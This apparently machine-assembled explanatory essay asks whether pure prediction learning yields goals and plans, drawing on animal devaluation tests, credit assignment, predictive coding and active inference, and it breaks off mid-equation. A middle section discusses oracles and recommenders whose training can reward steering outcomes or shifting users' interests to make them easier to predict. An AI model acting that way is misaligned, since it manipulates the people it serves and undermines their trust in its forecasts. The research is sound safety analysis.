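# Can learning to predict produce goal-directed behaviour and long-term plans?

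## The question and the terms it needs

Predictive processing is a theory of the brain with supporters in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will deliver next, compares the prediction with what arrives, and perceives, learns and acts in ways that shrink the difference. Engineers do something related when they train a neural network to predict the part of a text or video it has not seen yet. If a system learns only to predict, and its outputs happen to move a body, a cursor or a robot arm, will it come to pursue goals and keep pursuing them over many steps?

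lsusr, a pseudonymous writer on the discussion forum LessWrong, has given about the bluntest yes. Connect the neurons of a predictive network to motor outputs, lsusr wrote, and the network will learn to send outputs that minimise its surprise. Nobody has to program a goal on this view, because the network already has one, namely to keep its surprise low. (lsusr did not think that people work like this all the way down. Gambling doesn't fit, and lsusr put it down to a separate process in which dopamine reinforces behaviour that evolution favours. The claim under test is the one about the pure predictor.)

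The same post lists three parts that a strategic mind needs: a causal model of the world, a set of values, and a search procedure that simulates several futures and ranks them by those values. Prediction plausibly supplies the model, and lsusr offers low surprise as the value, but the wiring of the outputs does not supply the search. Critics have pointed to this gap, arguing that learning to predict is different from planning to avoid surprise. They have also asked why a system that avoids surprise would ever leave a dark, quiet room. Both objections are hard to assess without fixed definitions, because people use "prediction", "goal" and "plan" in several senses.

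### Predicting, acting and planning

*Prediction error* is the difference between what a system predicted it would observe and what it observed. For example, someone walking downstairs in the dark has a large prediction error when they step down for a last stair that isn't there.

*Self-supervised learning* is training in which the targets come from the data itself. For example, a reader can cover the next word of a newspaper article, guess it, and then uncover it to check the guess without a teacher. Predictive processing, a theory of the brain, also starts from comparing a guess with what actually arrives. According to the theory, a guest at a loud party hears a half-drowned sentence as whole because the guest's brain had already guessed the missing words.

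The people in these examples have so far only listened and read, not acted. A *policy* is a rule or sequence that determines which action follows which situation, such as taking an umbrella when the sky is grey and leaving it at home otherwise. A *reward* is a signal of how good or bad an event was, such as the tip at the end of a meal. *Reinforcement learning* is training that makes actions more likely when a reward follows them, possibly much later. For example, a waiter who finds over some months that guests tip better when the bread comes early will start bringing it early, even without knowing why this works.

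Reward and prediction error carry different information. After a wrong guess about the next word, the correct word shows what that guess should have been. A reward such as a waiter's tip comes after the whole meal, and a poor tip alone doesn't show whether the bread, the wine or a joke was to blame. Working out which earlier actions or connections were responsible for a later result is called *credit assignment*.

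A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what will follow from a situation and an action. For example, someone who knows that opening the window will blow the papers off the desk has a world model of that room. Such models can form without any reward. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews the classic case, in which rats that had wandered through a maze with no food in it later learned the way to food faster than rats new to the maze. Exploring apparently gave them a map, but they had no goal to use it for until there was food in the maze and they were hungry.

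The last term is *planner*, a procedure that compares possible action sequences by their predicted results and picks one. A traveller does this when he expects heavy traffic on the motorway on a Friday evening and books the train instead. Dolan and Dayan describe the textbook version as a tree. The present situation is the root, each available action opens a branch, and the planner searches the branches for the course with the highest total value. A planner needs a world model, but a system can have a world model without using it to plan.

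### Two tests for a goal

Heyes and Dickinson (1995) argue in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that evolution has fitted animals to their surroundings so well that their behaviour will look rational in natural conditions even when no belief or desire is behind it. They use the sunflower as an example of attributing desires too easily, because people say it wants the light when it turns towards the sun. To tell whether an animal is acting on beliefs and desires, researchers have to change the conditions.

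Animal psychologists do this with two manipulations, one for each part of their definition of a goal-directed action. Dolan and Dayan describe these parts as knowing what the action leads to and currently wanting that result.

The first manipulation devalues the outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual set-up, in which an animal learns to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then makes one of the two less desirable, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill of it. Another method, common with rats, is to pair the pellets with an injection that makes the animal sick. The animal then goes back to the lever, but pressing it no longer brings any food. If pellets still arrived, a rat could learn afresh that pressing now brings something nasty. Since none arrive, a rat that presses less must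 be combining two things it already knew, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting.

The second manipulation keeps the outcome just as desirable but breaks its link with the action. Food now comes whether or not the animal presses, and a goal-directed animal presses less. In a harsher version, the omission schedule, the action cancels or delays the food. Heyes and Dickinson report on a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because it had learned that the signal meant food. On an omission schedule, each peck cancelled the food. Without food, the signal lost its attraction and the bird gradually stopped pecking. The food then returned, which started the pecking again. This cycle happened twice in 40 trials, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bird pecked in order to eat.

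In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on mice that differed only in how much they had practised. The 27 mice pressed a lever for a flavoured drink; some had two days on the final training schedule and the others seven. The briefly trained mice pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had been working for than after filling up on a different one. For the mice with seven days of training, the choice of flavour made no detectable difference. In the omission test, a drink came every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the wait. The heavily trained mice pressed more and drank less than the briefly trained mice. The two groups had learned to press the lever about equally well at the start, but they later differed in whether their pressing still depended on the drink.

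Passing these tests is better evidence of goal-directed control than failing them is of habit. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that a confused or forgetful animal will also fail, so goal-directed control that is working badly can look like habit. An animal may also fail because the experimenter did not actually reduce the outcome's value. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected this of earlier studies in which people kept working for food after eating their fill, since they might have wanted the food for later. The team instead used money with 107 students, so that a response that used to earn some now lost some. Most of the students adjusted, whether they had trained for one day or three, and the ones who seemed stuck in a habit tended to be those for whom the devaluation had not worked.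 Likewise, before concluding that a machine ignores the value of an outcome, one has to check that it received the information that the value had changed.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, carried the idea over to machines with a definition in terms of cause and effect: something counts as an agent if it would switch to another policy once its actions began to have different effects. Their example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise on the opposite one. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability

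0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and choosing left with probability 0.30. Now put the cheese on the right only one time in ten and let the mouse find out. The two figures swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese goes left. They also swap if the cheese stays put and the ice changes, so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four. If the cheese stops being worth anything, both choices score zero, which is the devaluation test in miniature.

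### What a long-term plan adds

An agent's *horizon* is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which its actions have to fit together. A rat that presses a lever for a pellet it wants can pass both tests with a horizon of one step, but a coherent long-term plan requires more. For example, a gardener who wants tomatoes in August sows in March, though sowing brings her nothing at the time. If a late frost kills the seedlings, she sows again. If she learns in May that she will be moving to a flat with no garden, she buys pots or gives up on tomatoes. From here on, a plan means a series of actions whose early steps are chosen for their late effects. It also has to survive disturbance and change when the world changes in a way that matters to it.

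Length alone is poor evidence of a plan. Balleine and Dezfouli discuss the suggestion that habits are sequences of movements that practice has joined into a single unit. If so, a long and well-ordered performance could run from start to finish without a goal directing it. Persistence without revision is also poor evidence, since the pigeon on the omission schedule kept pecking even though pecking prevented the delivery of food.

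### Four cases

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes the thermostat as a memoryless policy, which acts only on the current temperature relative to the setting. It copes well with disturbances such as an open window, turning the heating on when the room cools. Turning the dial down switches the heating off, but this only looks like passing the devaluation test, because somebody has replaced the number that stands for the goal. The thermostat fails the other test, for which Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat would keep turning the heater on, making the room colder each time.

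They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat. They say the same of most policies produced by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to the effects of actions, but the frozen policy generally does not. A finished system's apparent purpose can therefore come largely from the process that created it, even after that process has ended.

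*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that keep pressing a lever for a pellet they would now refuse. This pressing is a habit, because it was rewarded in the past but no longer depends on whether the rats want the pellet. The amount of practice alone does not determine when a habit forms. In some procedures about 360 pairings of response and pellet are enough, yet rats that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after roughly 1,054. Predictability seems to matter more. Pressing became a habit when every tone brought a pellet but stayed goal-directed when only half of them did. With a different cue, a lever sliding into the box, habits formed in both cases. Bouton's explanation is that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is no longer in doubt. If that is right,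 better prediction went with less goal-direction in these rats, which is a reason to doubt that the two always increase together.

A traditional chess program is almost purely a planner. It lists its possible moves, the replies and the replies to those, scores the positions at the end, and plays the move that leads to the best one. It will give up a rook now for a checkmate several moves later, and if the opponent replies unexpectedly, it searches again from the new position. If someone reverses the scoring so that losing counts as winning, the program starts giving away its pieces on the next move, without retraining. Its play also adapts at once to a rule change in the part of the program that generates moves. But if the players change the rules at the board and nobody updates the program, it will keep planning for the old game, because a planner responds only to changes that its world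 model represents.

Given the heading of a recipe for lemon meringue pie, a *base model*, which is a language model trained only to predict text, will probably have the cook separate the eggs early on and keep the whites, which become meringue twenty lines later. The early step makes sense only because of the later one, but generations of cooks worked out that order, and the model may be repeating what they wrote. If the text then mentions that the oven has broken, a good model will change the pie into something that needs no baking. This looks like passing the animal tests, but a written recipe containing that sentence would probably continue the same way. The tests don't show whether the model has a goal or is only predicting how the recipe continues, because the cook in the text wants the pie, and the dispute is about whether the model wants anything.

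Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, refused to count next-word prediction as a goal in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), because predicting words does not influence them or change anything else in the world. Patel agreed that it was not a goal about the external world. His counter-example was a model that solves olympiad mathematics after further training by reinforcement, which does seem to have the goal of getting problems right, and Sutton allowed that a system could have the goal of finding a proof. They disagreed less about whether a bare predictor has goals than about whether it is a good foundation for a system that does. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, one commenter went further than Patel and argued that minimising prediction error, with no reward term, still produces intelligent systems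 that learn powerful abstractions. That may well be true, but it would not refute Sutton's point about goals. Sutton's argument is weaker for a model in use than for one in training, which cannot alter the text it predicts. Once the model's words run commands or move a cursor, they change the world, however the model was trained.

Researchers can then give the model something close to the animal tests. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through small text mazes one step at a time. When a locked door was in the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. A model acting purely from habit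 would have gone for the key nearly every time, so GPT-OSS-20B mostly passed, though the key still influenced some of its moves. The result is not direct evidence about prediction alone, because GPT-OSS-20B had gone through reinforcement learning after its training on text. Arghal and colleagues also warn against judging goal-directedness by behaviour alone, because a system can fail when the maze is too hard for it, and a system with some other goal can behave well when that serves its purpose.

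### Three readings of "alone"

The claim that minimising prediction error *alone* produces goals and plans has at least three readings, each stricter than the one before.

1. Prediction error is the only training signal. Nothing else adjusts the system's connections. A base model meets this condition, which leaves open how the system picks its outputs once training is over.
2. The system also chooses its actions to reduce prediction error. lsusr's network with motor outputs is supposed to do this. A base model doesn't obviously do it, since it continues a text in a likely way without steering the conversation towards subjects that it finds easy to predict.
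3. In addition, no goal comes in by another route, whether through built-in expectations, the training data, a prompt or a planner.

Much of the confusion comes from using evidence for a weak reading of the question to support a strict one. The recipe satisfies the condition on training, but the heading "lemon meringue pie" supplied the model's goal. A robot that expects its battery to be full, and acts to make that expectation come true, also satisfies the condition on action, but the expectation serves as its goal and was built in by an engineer.

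A defender of predictive processing could fairly object that no animal meets the third and strictest condition either, since evolution gave rats their hunger, for example. That seems right, so failing this condition shouldn't count against a system. But the system's goal still needs its own explanation, and calling the system predictive doesn't provide one.

For any system that people describe as a pure predictor, we can ask where the goal comes from and what carries information about late consequences back to early actions. The two questions are separate because a system can have a definite goal but no way to determine which of its current actions serve it.

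The gardener shows how much answers to the second question can differ. She may have learned to sow in March from earlier years, when sowing led to better harvests in August than not sowing. She may never have grown a tomato, but sow because she can picture the months between seed and fruit. Or she may be following her grandmother's calendar, which has "sow tomatoes" written under March. Her window sill looks the same in all three cases until there is a frost, which the calendar doesn't cover.

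## Learning to predict and acting to avoid surprise

In a discussion of predictive processing, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that "minimising prediction error" can describe two different algorithms. In the first, a person adjusts their beliefs to fit what they observe, then acts the way they believe they will act. Their preferences take the form of optimistic beliefs. For example, a man who is sure that he will be at the gym by seven gets out of bed and goes. Christiano did not consider this unusual, because someone who formed beliefs and then separately acted to get what they wanted would behave the same way.

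Someone running the second algorithm plans by working out how predictable their observations would be after each possible action, then choosing the action that leaves the least surprise. They might study a textbook so that the world puzzles them less afterwards, or lock themselves in a dark room. Christiano thought this algorithm was far more complicated to build than the first, although it sounds simpler, and he doubted that people run it. He also warned against treating evidence for the first algorithm as evidence for the second. For example, when the guest at the loud party hears a partly drowned-out sentence as whole, this supports the idea that brains fit beliefs to observations, but it isn't evidence about whether the guest chose that party because it would be predictable.

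lsusr's network with motor outputs needs the planning algorithm. It starts with no optimistic beliefs about the gym or anything else, and its only goal is supposed to be low surprise. So would training a network to predict also teach it to plan for predictability?

### How far the blame travels

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, argued in an exchange with lsusr that it would not. His argument concerns *gradient descent*, the standard way to train neural networks. After each error, the training procedure computes how the error would have changed if each connection had been slightly stronger. It does this by *backpropagation*, which starts at the output and works back through the network. The procedure then shifts every connection a little in the direction that lowers the error. The argument has four steps.

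1. Every prediction has an error of its own, which depends only on the prediction and the right answer.
2. The prediction came out of a chain of computations that the training procedure can access completely. The procedure can therefore trace the error back from each layer to the one before and work out what every connection contributed.
3. An action affects later observations through the world outside the network. A later error may depend on any of the system's earlier actions, but no link in the network represents this dependence.
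4. The procedure traces errors only along links in the network. A large error at noon therefore changes the connections that made the noon prediction and leaves alone the ones that chose an action at eleven.

Demski compared this to running a factory. If a product comes off the assembly line with a fault, the manager can trace the fault back through the stations to its source, because he controls the whole line. Bad quarterly profits are harder to explain. They may come from a poor reputation that the firm earned with products it shipped two years ago, which inspecting the line won't reveal. A reinforcement learner faces this second kind of problem. It can model how customers react and use the model to find the likely cause, or it can work without a model and adjust everything that came before a good or bad quarter.

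The argument allows for prediction over long spans of time. Some networks carry information forward in an internal memory, and backpropagation can trace an error back through that memory. A network that reads a novel can learn to keep a name from chapter one because the name helps it predict a sentence in chapter twenty. Backpropagation can't trace an error back to an action in this way when the action's effects return through a camera, because that path runs outside the network.

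lsusr first replied that local corrections add up to a lower error overall, at least for well-behaved functions. Demski didn't dispute this, but he had meant something else by "overall": whether a decision at one output can affect the loss at another output when no computation in the network connects the two.

lsusr's other reply was about noise. Suppose a network gets a burst of static whenever it does something harmful. The neurons responsible get a push in the right direction, lsusr argued, and the rest get pushes in random directions, so a weak signal remains. (He had in mind an experiment in which researchers trained cultured neurons to play the video game Pong in roughly this way.) Demski expected the static to corrupt the learning instead, since every neuron would adjust for an error that it hadn't caused. He allowed that the network might wander about while it was getting static and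 stay put when it wasn't, but he thought this would be much less efficient than reinforcement learning. lsusr agreed that the method was awful and claimed only that it worked. He also conceded the main point. The model he had described reduces surprise locally and does no strategic planning, unless complex machinery for planning happens to emerge in it.

### Two switches

A small example makes the disagreement precise. At step 1, a system pulls a quiet switch with probability p or a noisy one with probability 1 − p. At step 2, a light comes on. It is always green after the quiet switch, and equally likely to be green or red after the noisy one. The system has a record of which switch it pulled and must give a probability for each colour. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appeared.

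With practice, the system learns to give green a probability of 1 after the quiet switch, for a loss of −ln 1 = 0. After the noisy switch it can do no better than one half for each colour, for a loss of −ln ½ = 0.693. Its expected loss after learning is therefore

p × 0 + (1 − p) × 0.693 = (1 − p) × 0.693.

This is 0.347 if the system pulls the switches equally often and 0.069 if it pulls the quiet one nine times in ten. A system that acted to avoid surprise would raise p to 1, pulling only the quiet switch.

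Training on prediction error doesn't change p. Suppose the system pulled the noisy switch and the light was red. The loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the system gave to red after a noisy pull. Changing the connections that produce q changes this loss, but changing p has no effect on it because p isn't in the formula. The value of p affected how likely this case was to come up, but training takes the case as given and only improves the system's prediction.

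A *policy gradient*, one of the basic methods of reinforcement learning, does reach p. It makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed. Let the reward be minus the loss, and let p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so that training can adjust θ freely while p stays between 0 and 1. A quiet pull earns a reward of 0 and leaves θ where it was. A noisy pull earns −0.693. The derivative of ln(1 − p) with respect to θ is −p, so the noisy pull raises θ by 0.693 × p times the learning rate. Noisy pulls make up a share 1 − p of the total, which gives an average change of

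0.693 × p × (1 − p)

times the learning rate. This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so p climbs towards 1. Both training methods use the same measure of success, low prediction error. Only the policy gradient carries the result at step 2 back to the choice at step 1.

What if the system acts on its beliefs about how it will act, as in the first of Christiano's algorithms, and learns those beliefs by predicting its own pulls? After a quiet pull, training raises θ by 1 − p times the learning rate. After a noisy pull, it lowers θ by p times the learning rate. On average the change is

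p × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × p = 0.

At p = 0.9, for example, nine rises of 0.1 cancel one fall of 0.9. So p drifts without a preferred direction, and a run that starts at 0.5 is as likely to end up favouring the noisy switch as the quiet one. The system would lower its loss by becoming more predictable to itself, since its average loss on its own pulls is 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 0.325 at p = 0.9. Training does not push p towards this gain either, because it treats each pull as given.

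The example also shows that lsusr's reply about noise is partly right. In a real network, the connections that set p may also help to predict the colour. Once the system has learned the task, a quiet pull leaves no error, so the connections stay the same. A noisy pull always leaves an error, and correcting it changes the shared connections, and so p. Over a long run, p will therefore be near 1 more of the time, because these changes are rare there. This is a real tendency towards quiet, but unlike policy gradient updates, the individual changes are not directed towards it.

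### Predictive coding and backpropagation

lsusr's confidence rested partly on a mathematical result that connects brains to machine learning. *Predictive coding* is a specific model of how a brain might reduce its prediction errors. It adjusts each connection using only signals available at that connection, which neurons could plausibly do. Backpropagation seems to require signals to travel back through the whole network with great precision, and many neuroscientists doubt that a brain could manage this. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, showed that predictive coding can nevertheless arrive at the same corrections. Whittington and Bogacz had found this for simple layered networks in 2017. The later proof covers any computation made of differentiable steps, including the networks with memory that engineers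 use for text.

The procedure fixes the input at one end of the network and the right answer at the other. Each unit in between has a value, and the units that feed into it supply a prediction of that value. The gap between the two is the unit's error. The values then shift until the total squared error stops falling. At that point each unit's error equals the sum of the errors of the units it feeds, each multiplied by how strongly the unit influences that prediction:

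ε_i = Σ_j ε_j × (∂μ_j / ∂v_i).

Here ε is an error, v a value and μ a prediction, and the sum runs over the units j that unit i feeds. This is the chain rule of calculus, which backpropagation applies one layer at a time. Suppose a hidden unit has the value 1, the output doubles it to 2, and the right answer is 3. The error at the output is 1. The hidden unit's error settles at 1 × 2 = 2, because a small increase in the hidden value raises the output by twice as much. Backpropagation also gives 2. Millidge and colleagues compare the errors to tension in a chain. Backpropagation puts all the tension at one end and passes it along, while predictive coding lets it spread until the chain is in balance.

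*On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* (Rosenbaum, 2021) examines a condition on the equivalence. Predictions should shift along with the values they are based on, but then the errors no longer match those of backpropagation. To get the match, the modeller has to hold the predictions at the values they had before the network received the correct answer. With a suitable step size the match is then exact, but the procedure has become backpropagation with superfluous steps, so Rosenbaum questions whether it is any more biologically plausible. The strict version, in which the predictions do shift, learned to recognise handwritten digits about as well as backpropagation did, but took 31 seconds instead of 8. On a larger image-recognition network, its loss kept growing. Progress since then has been modest. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*,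 a 2025 thesis, reports competitive results for networks with more than 100 layers, on simple tasks.

Demski's argument would still hold even if predictive coding were exactly equivalent to backpropagation. The proof is about how to assign error within a network, given an input and a correct answer. In the two-switch example, the correct answer is the colour of the light. Both methods would distribute the error over the connections that predicted the colour, and neither would change p. The equivalence isn't evidence against planning either. Reinforcement learning also uses backpropagation, so if predictive coding can replace it, a reinforcement learner could presumably use predictive coding too. Millidge and colleagues mention that engineers have differentiated through physics simulators and planning algorithms. If the network's computation included a model of the switches, error could propagate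 through that model to the choice of switch. But the equivalence doesn't make a system minimise the loss it predicts for the future, so someone would still have to build it to do so.

*Persistence, Exposure, and Credit Routing in Linear Temporal Predictive Coding*, a paper from October 2026, studies a version of predictive coding that goes through a sequence one moment at a time, inferring the present state from the current observation and what the previous state predicted. The method's standard learning rule omits the credit that earlier states should get for later errors, which ordinary backpropagation through a network's memory includes. This more brain-like method can therefore have a harder time learning what to remember, even when it doesn't have to act.

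### When predictions change what they predict

A prediction often affects what the right answer is, but the first step of Demski's argument treats the two as independent. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the worry that an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions, has an incentive to give answers that make the world more predictable if people judge it by its accuracy. For instance, a trusted oracle that forecasts rising share prices may set off the buying that makes them rise.

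Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supplied a mathematical framework for such cases. One of their examples is a bank that considers an applicant likely to default, charges a high interest rate for that reason, and so makes the default more likely. Let D(θ) stand for the data that appear when a model with settings θ is in use, and let ℓ be the model's loss. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

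PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The settings θ appear in both the loss and the data. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that this one brings about. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which measures each model's loss on the data that model brings about.

A biased coin, simplified from an example in the same paper, shows how the two differ. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. Someone who starts at 50% and keeps refitting the forecast to the latest results moves to 70%, then 74%, then 74.8%, and eventually settles at 75%. The forecast is stable there because the coin does land heads 75% of the time, and its average squared error is 0.1875.

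The optimal forecast is 83.3%, which gives an average squared error of 0.1833. This forecast is an exaggeration, since the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time. Exaggerating adds some error, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. In the notation of Perdomo and colleagues, μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence, both 0.2 here. The stable forecast is μ/(1 − ε) above one half, and the optimal forecast is μ/(1 − 2ε) above one half.

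Refitting never finds the exaggerated forecast, because each round treats the coin from the previous round as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl that curves everywhere) and the data change little enough in response to the model. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. They also gave conditions under which stable and optimal models lie close together. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where the methods that find stable models end up at the highest performative risk, which suggests that these methods do not steer the world towards low error.

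A predictor can have a large influence on outcomes without steering them, and that influence can be hard to notice. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to construct predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. A bank with such a model would see its default forecasts confirmed year after year, but couldn't tell from their accuracy how many of the defaults its own interest rates had caused.

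### Which training set-ups reward steering

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a two-step cycle in which developers optimise a model and its deployment then shifts the data. Whether training rewards steering depends on whether the optimising step takes the shift into account.

Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* analyses this for an oracle that reports probabilities. If training differentiates the score for the outcome that occurred, taking that outcome as given, the oracle moves towards forecasts that are true once it has made them, like the 75% for the coin. If training instead differentiates the average score, including the forecast's effect on the outcome, the oracle moves towards the exaggerated 83.3%. Policy gradients have this second effect, and so does Q-learning, which estimates the average score for each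 possible forecast and picks the forecast with the highest estimate. Self-supervised training on historical data gives steering no advantage, because the system's outputs can't change the past.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. They call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training. The worry about oracles establishes only that an incentive is present.

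In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the accurate prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying at the next step. This inaccurate prediction adds about 0.25 to the learner's squared error per step but removes the error due to the first number's variance. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never used this strategy.

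The team then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations now often failed the test, although the loss and the task were the same. The gradient still did not include the later benefit, but learners that happened to have made their surroundings easier to predict had lower errors when copying took place, so they spread.

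A second test shows that this can happen even with a horizon of one step. At each step the learner can cooperate, which lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. The researchers set it to maximise only the immediate reward, so it should never cooperate. With Q-learning and no population, it still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It rarely changed its action, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated the step before too and was receiving the benefit from that step. In its estimates, the learner attributed that benefit to its current action.

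Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which article a user will click on. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they got came back less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the audience faster. At equal accuracy, it caused a larger shift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, and weaker learners caused a smaller one. The environment was a toy one, and the researchers had built in the influence on users, but the result suggests that more capable predictors are better at exploiting an incentive once training reveals it. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely removed the problem in the two simple tests but failed in the news service.

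In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to exclude such incentives by design. They call training *consequence-invariant* if its objective and updates depend only on a fixed dataset and the system's initial assumptions. The predictor may still forecast what would happen if its operators released a particular answer. Developers may record the actual effects in the dataset for a later training run, but they may not use them to choose between saved versions of the current model. This last rule is easy to break by accident. For example, a company breaks it by trying two versions on live users and keeping the one with the lower error, which is a manual form of population-based training.

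| Training set-up | How it treats the effects of the system's outputs | Does it reward steering? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on a fixed dataset | The outputs can't affect the data | No |
| Gradient descent on the system's own sampled actions | Takes each action as given | No, the actions drift |
| Retraining on data collected during use | Takes the latest data as given | No, but predictions can become self-fulfilling |
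| Policy gradient with prediction error as the cost | Credits outputs with the errors that follow | Yes |
| Q-learning with prediction error as the cost | Averages the errors that go with each output | Yes |
| Population-based training on prediction error | Copies the learners that end up with low error | Yes |
| Choosing between versions by their error in use | Keeps the version that ended up with low error | Yes |

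A "no" in the table means that training doesn't favour steering, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained system won't steer. Treutlein and Hudson note that, on new inputs, a model may pursue a different objective from the one that training rewarded, and lsusr conceded a similar possibility, that unplanned machinery could emerge. Bengio and colleagues respond with an upper bound, C × R, on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training loss, before training has favoured any of them, and C is the factor by which training might increase that share. They argue, without measuring either number, that R is tiny because a harmful plan would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because no training signal favours such errors.

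The weak point is the training data, as Bengio and colleagues themselves think that training on human text plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives. To prevent this, their design relabels most text as a record of what somebody claimed. A network can better predict what people write if it can work out what a person with a plan would do next. If planning does emerge in a pure predictor, it is more likely to come from imitating the people in its data than from trying to make the world easier to predict, because only the imitation lowers the training loss.

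## Goals written as fixed expectations

*Active inference* is a branch of predictive processing developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators. According to this theory, all action works like the trip to the gym in Christiano's example, with a belief serving as the goal. In the two-switch example, training on prediction error didn't push the system towards the quiet switch. But a system with an expectation it can't give up can remove the error only by changing what it observes.

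### How a prediction moves an arm

The account starts from *proprioception*, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. In many models of movement, the brain works out a command for each muscle. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, proposed that the brain instead sends down a prediction of sensations. Vance (2017), in *Action Prevents Error*, traces this process in someone reaching for a cup.

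1. The intention to reach takes the form of an expectation, high up in the motor system, that the hand is moving towards the cup.
2. Lower levels turn this into a detailed forecast of what the muscles should be reporting at each moment.
3. The forecast arrives in the spinal cord along with the actual signals from the muscles. The hand is still on the table, so the two disagree.
4. Motor neurons pass the disagreement on to the muscles, which contract. This is the kind of circuit that makes the leg kick when a doctor taps the knee.
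5. The arm moves until the sensations match the forecast, and then there is no error left to drive it.

In this account of movement, a reflex removes the error before it can change the prediction, whereas in vision the error travels upwards and corrects the prediction. Adams and colleagues say that the body fulfils these predictions about movement instead of correcting them. This would spare the brain the difficult task of working out which muscle commands will produce a wanted result. It would only have to work out what the result would feel like, which is easier, and reflexes would produce the movement.

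Adams and colleagues argue from anatomy that the fibres running down from the motor cortex resemble those that carry predictions in the visual system. Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, add as evidence that damage to these fibres, for instance from a stroke, leaves patients with exaggerated reflexes, as if the error had been amplified. But they mention a rival explanation, in which the damage shifts the muscle length at which the reflex starts. Both explanations involve feedback loops with adjustable targets. There is good evidence for such loops, but it doesn't show whether the targets are predictions.

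### Two degrees too cold

Whether an error changes the expectation or the world is supposed to depend on *precision*, which is the inverse of variance and measures how reliable the system takes a signal to be. Suppose a body expects a temperature of 37 °C and its sensor reads 35. Let m be its estimate of the temperature, s the reading, and π_e and π_s the precisions of the expectation and the sensor. The total precision-weighted error is

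F = ½ π_e (m − 37)² + ½ π_s (s − m)².

This is a simple case of *free energy*, a quantity that is never smaller than surprise and that a system can compute more easily. (Terms that don't matter here are left out.) Perception changes m until F is as small as possible, which happens at

m = (37 π_e + s π_s) / (π_e + π_s).

With precisions of 100 for the expectation and 1 for the sensor, m = (3,700 + 35) / 101 = 36.98. The estimate has hardly moved from 37, and changing it further would not help. The body has to act, for example by shivering, to close the remaining gap of 1.98 degrees between the estimate and the sensor reading. With the precisions reversed, m = (37 + 3,500) / 101 = 35.02, and the estimate almost agrees with the sensor.

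People often summarise this by saying that a confident expectation leads to action and a weak one to revision. The equation for action in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* (2013) gives a less tidy result. If a stands for the amount of shivering, then in this example

rate of change of a = −(∂s/∂a) × π_s (s − m).

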